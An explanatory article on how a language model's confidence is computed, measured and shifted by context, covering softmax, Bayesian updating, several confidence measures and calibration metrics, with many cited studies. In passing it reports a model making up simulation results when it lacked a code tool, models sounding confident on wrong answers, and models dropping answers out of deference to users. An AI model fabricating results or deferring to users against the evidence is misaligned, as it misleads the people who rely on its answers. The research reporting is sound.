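# How a language model's confidence depends on the context it is given

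## What a model's confidence is and why it depends on context

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots, search assistants and coding agents run on such models. Their answers are sometimes wrong but nearly always fluent, so people who build or use these systems want some sign of which answers to trust. One possible sign is the model's confidence, a number or phrase that expresses the model's estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. A medical tool might show only answers above a set confidence level, and an agent might search the web when its confidence is low.

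A model computes its confidence in an answer anew each time from its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. A change in that text can therefore change the confidence even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how large the change can be. They collected answers to four sets of questions from five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B). They then computed the probability that each model gave to its own same answers after two different prompts. The average probability per token was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the longer prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and the chance that it was right.

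### From text to probabilities

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In their survey of more than 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, give the example of "This is preposterous!", which a model might split into six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. A vocabulary usually holds between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens. For every one of them the network computes a logit, a raw score that can be positive or negative and is higher for tokens more likely to come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

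pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

Here xₖ is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the tokens in the same order, and the division makes the results add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. A low temperature gives more of the probability to the tokens with the highest logits, and a high one spreads it more evenly.

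This yields one token. To get a whole answer, the software picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random with weighted odds, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example "Who directed Fight Club?". The first pass may yield "David", and the second pass, with "David" now in the input, may yield "Fincher". The probability of the full answer is the product of the two token probabilities. If the software had drawn "Quentin" first, "Tarantino" would have had a high probability as the second token, even though the answer is wrong.

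Every probability in this process is conditional on the text so far, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. Changing one word can be enough to reverse which tokens are likely. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". The model therefore has no neutral, context-free confidence for the context to distort. A bare question is a context too, so the 0.149 that Kim and Kang measured there is no more the model's "real" confidence than the 0.732.

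In ordinary use the context has several parts:

- instructions, from the company that runs the service and from the user ("answer in one word", "you are a careful physician");
- the wording of the question;
- worked examples, which are sample questions with answers that show the model what kind of reply to give;
- documents, such as web pages that a search step has fetched;
- earlier turns of the conversation, a turn being one message and the reply to it;
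- the model's own output so far, including any reasoning it wrote before the answer.

The network receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Markers separate the user's text from the model's, but the network applies the same calculation to the whole sequence.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is asked "Which city lies farther north, Rome or New York?" and gives "Rome" a logit of 2 and "New York" a logit of 1. Researchers who study multiple-choice questions often apply the softmax to the answer options alone. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) does this with four options. With two options and a temperature of 1, the probability of the favoured option depends only on the gap d between the logits and equals 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). The gap here is 1, so Rome gets a probability of 0.73.

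When someone adds a paragraph with the latitudes of both cities before the question, the gap between the logits widens to 3 and Rome's probability rises to 0.95. Rome is about one degree farther north, so the rise is an improvement here. But a paragraph with invented latitudes could move the gap to −3, and New York would then get the 0.95. The softmax converts logits to probabilities without checking whether the paragraph is true. If a model is to respond less to dubious text than to sound text, the difference has to arise earlier, when the trained network computes the logits.

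The size of a shift is also easy to misread on the probability scale. Widening the gap by 2 raised Rome's probability from 0.73 to 0.95. Widening it by another 2 would raise the probability only to 0.993, which looks like a much smaller change even though the shift in logits is the same size.

### Confidence, uncertainty and what a model writes about itself

A model's confidence applies to one particular answer, while its uncertainty applies to the question as the model received it and measures how spread out the possible answers are. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) write uncertainty as U(x), a function of the input x alone, and confidence as C(x, s), a function of the input and a particular response s. For example, if the question is what the capital of France is, uncertainty takes into account Paris, Lyon, Toulouse and every other plausible reply, while confidence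 can be the probability of Paris (*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, 2025).

*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) treats uncertainty and lack of confidence as mostly interchangeable and reports that a large part of the literature does the same. This can hide the effect of context. If the invented latitudes lower the model's confidence in Rome from 0.95 to 0.05, the spread over the two cities stays the same. A wide spread also doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge. Lin and colleagues (2023) asked when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

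A model can express confidence in words, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "90%", or exhibit it through its probabilities and how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Keeling and Street note that if 95 of 100 runs name David Fincher, one can infer a confidence of about 95%. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the expressed kind linguistic and the exhibited kind intrinsic. They argue that the two should match, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again. They say current models are far from this and tend to sound decisive even when their repeated answers conflict.

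Both kinds of confidence are imperfect measures. Keeling and Street stress that exhibited confidence depends on settings outside the model. In the Rome example, a logit gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. Outsiders also cannot access the logits of many leading commercial models, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from open-weight models. The model generates its expressed confidence from the context, as it does any other text, so a leading instruction can affect both the answer and the confidence the model then states in it. Verbal expressions of confidence are also vague. When Terranova and colleagues asked English speakers to put a lower and an upper bound on how sure an AI's hedged answer sounded, the bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average.

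It is an open question whether a model has confidence in the sense that a person does. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that models do, but they find the evidence inconclusive and warn that existing techniques might fail to measure such a state even if it exists. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer only needs a confidence score that predicts whether the answer is correct.

### What confidence ought to do when the context changes

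Researchers usually judge a model's confidence by its calibration. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. It is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Kim and Kang's results show why calibration is always relative to a context. They changed the prompt but kept the answers fixed, so accuracy stayed the same. After the bare question, the average token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but after the longer prompt it was above accuracy in all 20.

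A model can also be well calibrated without responding to evidence. A model that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Yona and colleagues point out, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A study of context therefore needs a standard for how confidence should change. Useful evidence should raise confidence in a correct answer and lower it in a wrong one. Irrelevant text should not change it, and conflicting evidence should lower it in proportion to that evidence's reliability.

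Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two rival answers, A and B, it reads:

odds of A after the evidence = odds of A before × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this evidence would be if A were the right answer than if B were. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and in the two-city example the logarithm of the odds is the logit gap. The paragraph of latitudes added 2 to the gap, which is a likelihood ratio of e², or about 7.4. That is the correct change for a source that names the right city 88% of the time, but too large for a less reliable one. The table starts from the 0.73 for Rome and shows the probability the rule would give after one source has named a city.

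| How often the source is right | Confidence in Rome if it names Rome | Confidence in Rome if it names New York |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 88% | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 99% | 0.996 | 0.03 |

Outside such examples, the inputs are mostly unknown. Nobody can look up how often an anonymous web page is right about a given topic, or how likely a search engine was to return that page rather than another. The starting odds are just as doubtful, since they also come from a context. The rule also allows multiplying the likelihood ratios of separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent given the true answer. Two independent sources that are each 88% reliable should raise the probability of Rome to 0.99, but if one copied the other, it should stay at 0.95.

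Researchers have found two ways to supply the missing values. One is to stipulate them. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins, put the starting probabilities and the exact behaviour of each laboratory test into the context, and compared each model's updated probabilities with the correct ones. Five open-weight models answering without step-by-step reasoning (Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen-3.6-35B) were far from the correct probabilities after a few test results. The three that support reasoning, the Gemma models and Qwen-3.6, came close when it was switched on. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it had no tool for running code, but did well once it had one.

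The other way is to take the inputs from the model itself. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying models that defer too readily to users, defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities one can elicit from it, and elicits both the starting probability and the likelihoods. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did something similar with token probabilities in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* They measured, for instance, how far the remark "I prefer reading social observers" shifted a model from Shakespeare towards Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author, and compared that with the shift the model's own likelihoods required. They tested base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, none above about 15 billion parameters. All of them moved too little. In the ten models with listed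 figures, log odds rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 for each unit that Bayes' theorem required. This kind of test can establish only consistency, however, so a model with badly wrong likelihoods could still pass it.

We can get around the unknown inputs by measuring how often the model answers correctly in each context. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) requires that when evidence changes a model's chance of being right, its confidence should change by the same amount. In one case, a newborn has a bowel obstruction caused by Hirschsprung disease. Qwen3.5-9B named the disease in 2 of 10 attempts when given only the history, 4 of 10 when given an X-ray as well, and 10 of 10 when a biopsy was added. Before the model gave a diagnosis, Li and colleagues used its logits to measure its confidence that it had enough information to answer correctly. That confidence was 0.96, 0.99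 and 1.00 in the three contexts. It rose with accuracy, but by so little that it was almost no use for deciding whether to order the biopsy.

This measure and Bayes' rule can imply different confidence levels after irrelevant text. A page of padding is not evidence, so under Bayes' rule it should not change any probability. But padding may also distract a model into making more mistakes, in which case an unchanged confidence would be too high. A drop in confidence after irrelevant text is therefore a fault only if accuracy held up, and we can't tell whether it did from an experiment that records only confidence.

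## How confidence is read from a model

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an answer in several ways, and the scores can differ widely. Suppose a model correctly answers the question "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?" with "St. Louis, Missouri." The scores below for this answer are invented to show how each measure works.

Researchers often compare confidence measures on real data using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, a measure can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

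### The probability of the answer's text

Sequence likelihood is the probability that the model assigned to the exact text of its answer. It requires access to the logits but costs almost nothing, because the model computed the probabilities while writing. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, write it as a sum of logarithms:

C = Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and sᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. If the tokens "St", ". Louis" and ", Missouri" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.95 and 0.3, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.17. Each extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones whether or not they are right. The usual remedy is to divide C by the number of tokens. Exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.56.

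Length normalisation doesn't always help. Lin and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it raised Gemma's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76, but on TriviaQA it slightly lowered the AUROC of all three models.

A bigger problem is that sequence likelihood is the probability of one particular wording, while the user cares about the meaning. In the example, the 0.3 for ", Missouri" reflects uncertainty about whether to add the state. It lowers the score even though it has nothing to do with which city hosted the Games.

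Contextualised sequence likelihood, which Lin and colleagues propose, keeps the log probabilities but gives the tokens unequal weights. The weights come from attention, the mechanism by which the network draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. The method has three steps:

1. Put the question and the answer into a new prompt that asks the model whether the answer is correct.
2. Ignore the verdict, and record how much attention the last token of this prompt gives to each token of the answer.
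3. Scale these amounts so that they add up to 1, multiply each token's log probability by its weight, and add up the results.

A language model has many attention heads (Mistral-7B has 1,024), each with its own pattern of attention, and most are of little use for measuring confidence. Lin and colleagues therefore tested each head on questions with known answers and averaged the attention weights from the ten heads that best predicted whether the model's answer was correct.

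With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score for the Olympics answer rises from 0.56 to 0.67. If the question had asked for the state instead, ", Missouri" should receive most of the weight and the score would fall. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B's AUROC was 0.71 with ordinary length normalisation and 0.77 with this method. When Lin and colleagues chose the attention heads on a different dataset, the gain shrank from 5.6 points to 1.7, so the method works best when the heads are chosen using labelled questions similar to those it will be used on.

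### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that the larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where each answer is a single letter, so wording plays no part. The P(True) method turns any answer into a question of this kind. The prompt shows the question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and the probability of "(A)" is the score. The method requires one more short pass through the model and access to its logits.

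When the 52-billion-parameter model gave an answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was correct far more often than its answers in general. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped on short-answer tasks. P(True) did worse in Lin and colleagues' tests two years later. Its AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 and was lower than that of length-normalised sequence likelihood in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

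Verbalised confidence is simpler still. The model responds to an elicitation prompt by writing a number, such as a percentage, or choosing a phrase from a list that might run from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For example, it might write "95%" after its Olympics answer. This method uses a few tokens and works with any model that can follow the instruction.

Models asked to state their confidence as a number mostly use a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

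A model's stated confidence may also track its willingness to commit to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B answer multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning and rate their confidence. Later each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the token probabilities of the same answers. The ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness.

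Kumaran tested whether the ratings reflect only correctness and predict the decision just because the models withhold any answer rated below some cut-off. After the part of each rating that the token probabilities could account for was removed, the remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand behind an answer. The gap between predicting decisions and predicting correctness also appeared in four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

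### Asking the same question several times

Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that agree with an answer. The temperature has to be above zero, since otherwise the samples would be nearly identical. Suppose ten runs of the Olympics question yield "St. Louis" four times, "St. Louis, Missouri" twice, "Saint Louis" once, "Chicago" twice and "Paris" once. "St. Louis, Missouri" scores 0.2 if only identical strings count as agreement, and 0.7 if answers with the same meaning also count.

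Agreement is easy to judge when answers are numbers or letters, but comparing free-text samples usually requires another model. Self-consistency also fails when a model has firmly learned something false, because the same error appears in every sample and scores 1. Conversely, correct samples can disagree and score low when a question has several defensible answers, as with the Eagles' Super Bowl win.

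Semantic entropy uses the same samples to measure uncertainty. One groups the samples by meaning, takes the share p(c) of samples in each group c, and computes

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The groups for St. Louis, Chicago and Paris have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 with natural logarithms. Counting the five different strings as separate answers would give 1.47 and make the model look much less certain than it is. The entropy is zero when all samples have the same meaning, and its maximum for ten samples is 2.30. It describes the question as a whole, so "St. Louis" and "Chicago" share the value of 0.80. Rating a particular answer requires a further step, such as taking the largest group's answer.

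*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) compared semantic entropy with stated confidence on 270 questions. It tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and used GPT-4o-mini to group the samples. When the model answered without reasoning first, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, while the percentage the model stated with its answer had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. But semantic entropy used an average of 218 generated tokens per question, compared with 15 for the stated percentage, and the grouping required extra computation.

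### Classifiers trained on hidden states

As a language model turns text into logits, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. Researchers can record these hidden states for many questions with known answers and train a small classifier to predict from them whether the model's answer is right. The classifier takes little compute to run, but building it requires labelled data and access to the model's hidden states. It may also learn which kinds of question are difficult in its training data, which may not help on other data. Suppose such a classifier gives the Olympics answer a score of 0.64.

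P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is an early measure of a model's confidence. It is the estimated probability that the model will answer a question correctly, made before the model has proposed any answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict how often its answers to each question were right. P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on school maths problems.

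*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested whether P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, measured the model's own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. The paper compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using only questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Each model's average P(IK) was 46% to 48% on the questions it alone got right and 41% on those only the other got right, so the score reflected some self-knowledge, but not much.

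The training had used questions without supporting documents, but P(IK) still changed when a document was added. The 52-billion-parameter model gave 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" and 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before it. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and short ones raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find in them.

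P(IK) also generally rose as the model saw more of a hint for a maths problem. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced a lower P(IK) than good hints, though Kadavath and colleagues note that the models were "partially fooled". Hints from unrelated problems lowered P(IK). These changes are mostly in the right direction, but it is unclear whether they are the right size, because the comparisons don't measure how much the articles and hints improved accuracy.

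Later work suggests that much of what such classifiers detect can also be read from the model's output logits. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions to check, half of them invalid. It answered "yes" to every one. A classifier on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, while the gap between the model's own logits for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89. The "yes" logit was always higher, but the gap tended to be larger for valid conclusions. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the classifier's advantage over the logit gap shrank to 0.008.

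Other comparisons also found small gains. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over prompt features. A classifier in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicted sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems, but its advantage over a baseline using the model's output entropy was too small to distinguish from chance. Hidden states may be more useful for comparing answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states early in a model's reasoning added little across questions after accounting for difficulty, but could still separate two answers to one question.

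### One answer, eight scores

The table collects the invented scores for "St. Louis, Missouri".

| Measure | Score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.17 | Logits |
| Sequence likelihood, length-normalised | 0.56 | Logits |
| Contextualised sequence likelihood | 0.67 | Logits, attention and labelled questions |
| P(True) | 0.81 | Logits and a second prompt |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.95 | A few more tokens |
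| Self-consistency, by meaning | 0.70 | Ten samples and a way to compare them |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 (0 is most certain) | Ten samples and a way to group them |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.64 | Hidden states and labelled questions |

A service that shows only answers with confidence above 0.75 would show this one if it used P(True) or verbalised confidence, but withhold it if it used self-consistency, the classifier or any form of sequence likelihood. Semantic entropy needs a separate threshold because higher values mean lower confidence. The scores are compatible because they measure different quantities, such as the probability of an exact wording, the probability of the word "true" and the share of samples naming one city.

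### The elicitation prompt is context too

Any text that asks for confidence becomes part of the context and can change the score. When Kim and Kang replaced the bare question with a longer prompt, token probabilities jumped and the ranking of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76. The stated confidence in those answers, which Kim and Kang held fixed, had an AUROC of 0.70, so it looked better than token probabilities read after the bare question but worse than those read after the longer prompt.

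An instruction that asked only for a short guess was enough to erase the advantage of stated confidence, so the request for a confidence score was not the main cause. Kim and Kang advise setting any confidence threshold under the prompt that the system will use.

Stated confidence is also sensitive to details of the prompt. Kim and Kang gave the same models correct trivia answers in two accepted forms, and the models reported 11 points more confidence on average in the dataset's standard form than in the first listed alternative. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares prompts that present an answer as the model's own with prompts that present it as the user's, which can also affect stated confidence.

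The meaning of a model's stated confidence depends on when the prompt asks for it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence stated after answering, which estimates whether that particular answer is right. Reasoning before answering can make stated confidence more informative without making the answers much better. When Podolak and Verma had their DeepSeek model reason for about 220 tokens on factual questions, accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

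Dai and Wang varied the answer scale and kept the rest of the prompt the same. They measured how well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers, adjusted for task difficulty, with 1 meaning that it captured all the available information. All seven models in this part of the study scored higher with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 60 to 100 lowered the two models' scores to 0.69 and 0.58, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top. The models answered the questions again for each scale, so individual answers may have changed, but overall accuracy stayed about the same.

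A light rewording seems to do less harm. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two near-synonymous requests for a score between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests that the ranking of answers stayed mostly the same, though the average score could still have shifted. Asking for phrases instead of numbers is a larger change. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models of up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble giving consistent confidence when they had to choose from a list of phrases.

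### Persistence when asked to reconsider

A user can also test a model's confidence by asking it to think again and seeing whether it keeps its answer. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) compared this persistence with self-reported confidence scores from 0 to 100 in GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2.

The models' confidence scores were a poor guide to whether they would keep their answers. On 250 questions about whether an argument is logically valid, GPT-4-turbo gave every answer a confidence score of 100, although only 66% were right. After the prompt "Please think again carefully", it changed 88% of its answers, and accuracy fell to 45%. Mistral Large 2 scored all its answers at 95 or 100, then changed 98% of them. GPT-4o scored every answer at 100 but changed only 18%.

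When a model kept its answer, that was still some evidence the answer was right. The answers that GPT-4-turbo kept were right 93% of the time. However, the wording of the request greatly affected how many answers changed on 187 questions about cause and effect.

| Request to reconsider | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please think again carefully" | 17% | 61% | 87% |
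| The same, with a note that double-checking is routine | 4% | 50% | 71% |
| The same note, after the model had given a confidence score | 2% | 33% | 1% |

Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models have no "internally coherent sense of confidence". Their results fit that view but don't establish it. They note that a request to think again can imply that the first answer was wrong. A model may therefore switch answers because it defers to the user, not because it was unsure.

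Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, offer a different explanation for why measures of confidence disagree. In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, they found that stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after they accounted for token probabilities. From this and an analysis of internal activations, they argue that stated confidence and token probabilities each capture only part of a richer internal state. If so, the two measures can disagree while both reflecting the same underlying state.

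### When the provider hides the logits

Verbalised confidence, self-consistency and persistence need only the model's text, so they work with any commercial model. Semantic entropy also needs only text if one computes it from the number of samples in each group, as Podolak and Verma did. One can approximate P(True) from text by asking the true-or-false question many times and counting the replies. Sequence likelihood requires token probabilities, which some providers supply. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, obtained them for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Contextualised sequence likelihood and hidden-state classifiers require access to the network's internals, which in practice limits outside researchers to open-weight models.

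Kumaran describes verbalised confidence as the only measure available for many widely used models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) points out that sampling is an alternative. However, ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer, and each can run to thousands of tokens if the model reasons at length before answering.

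## How to test whether context changes confidence for good reason

When adding a document to the context raises a model's confidence, its answers may have become more accurate, or it may be giving the same wrong answers with more confidence. To tell these cases apart, researchers use matched comparisons, in which they ask the same question with versions of the context that differ in only one part. For each version, they record the answer, whether it is correct, and the model's confidence. Comparing each question only with itself rules out differences between questions as an explanation for the result.

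In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) did this with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had a second version with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. Thirty-eight models answered both versions, with and without a request to explain, five times each. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

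In separate calls, the models rated the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10 without solving it. On average, they rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier. That difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but difficulty ratings that followed accuracy would have gone up. The five repeats didn't reveal the lower accuracy either, since the models stuck to one answer about as often with the passage as without it.

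### Controls

Adding text to a prompt makes it longer, moves the question to a later position, and introduces new words, which may or may not carry useful information. Controls help to separate the effects of these changes.

The simplest control is the bare question with no added context, which gives a baseline.

A second control replaces the added text with filler of equal length. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) studied worked examples, which made prompts five to eight times longer, by swapping them for random text and measuring how far the hidden states of 12 open-weight models moved. The random text shifted the hidden states 79% as far as the real examples did in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 14% as far in Granite 3.1 8B. These results are about hidden states, but a change in confidence could also come from either the length of the added text or its content.

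Filler can have its own effects. Random text looks unlike anything a user would write, and coherent text can expose the model to wrong answers. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) used solutions to unrelated problems as filler, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers that followed matched an answer in the filler.

A third control keeps the words but shuffles their order. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measured how well Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B predicted a 30-token passage after the original preceding text, and again after the same tokens in random order. It also tried 20 random orders, in case a single order was unusual. *Learning from Context* (2026) shuffled only the older words and left those just before the target in place.

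Shuffling preserves the topic and any repeated words. A scrambled article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame still contains "Idaho", so it could still raise confidence in the right state. When the context holds several documents, researchers can also reorder the documents without changing their text. Confidence should then stay the same, because the evidence has not changed.

Finally, researchers need repeated samples to estimate how much answers vary by chance. A model that gives a certain answer 70% of the time can give it in five of ten runs under one context and nine of ten under another, even if the context has no effect. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but may not remove it. Akimitsu's models sometimes changed their answers at that setting.

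### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

After such an experiment, the researcher has a confidence cᵢ for each answer and a mark yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard calibration measures can be computed from these values alone. Yet they found no calibration score in any of the nine recent model reports they checked, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

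Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so researchers often also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

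The choice of bins can change the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.62 and are right 72% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.68 and are right 58% of the time. A single bin from 0.6 to 0.7 has an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 65%, so the ECE is 0. Splitting that bin at 0.65 raises the ECE to 0.10.

Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, and ECE counts every gap as an error. If a model gives 20 answers a confidence of 0.7 and its true accuracy is 70%, the gap will still average about 0.08. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found that ECE with 15 equally wide bins was large on samples of 200. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave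 less biased estimates.

This matters for studies of context because dividing the data by context makes each sample smaller. The bias also depends on accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows for image classifiers. A context that changes accuracy could therefore change the measured ECE even if the true calibration error stayed the same.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

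Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A wrong answer adds 0.81 to the sum if the model's confidence was 0.9, and 0.36 if it was 0.6. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

The Brier score reflects accuracy and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as calibration. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. One that gives every answer 0.7 and is right 90% of the time is underconfident but gets a better score, 0.13, because lower is better. A context that makes questions easier can therefore improve the Brier score while making calibration worse.

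Some studies of multiple-choice questions add up the squared errors over all the options. That version runs from 0 to 2, and an even guess over four options scores 0.75, as *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) notes. Its values can't be compared with those of the version above.

The formula for AUROC, where c⁺ is the confidence of a random correct answer and c⁻ that of a random wrong one, counts a tie as half:

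AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the example of a model that could have a perfect AUROC without ever giving a confidence above 0.001. A context that raised every confidence by the same amount would leave AUROC unchanged but could cause severe overconfidence.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two imaginary models to show how the measures can disagree. The last three rows follow from the formulas.

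| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Confidence when right | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

ECE favours A, but only B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust.

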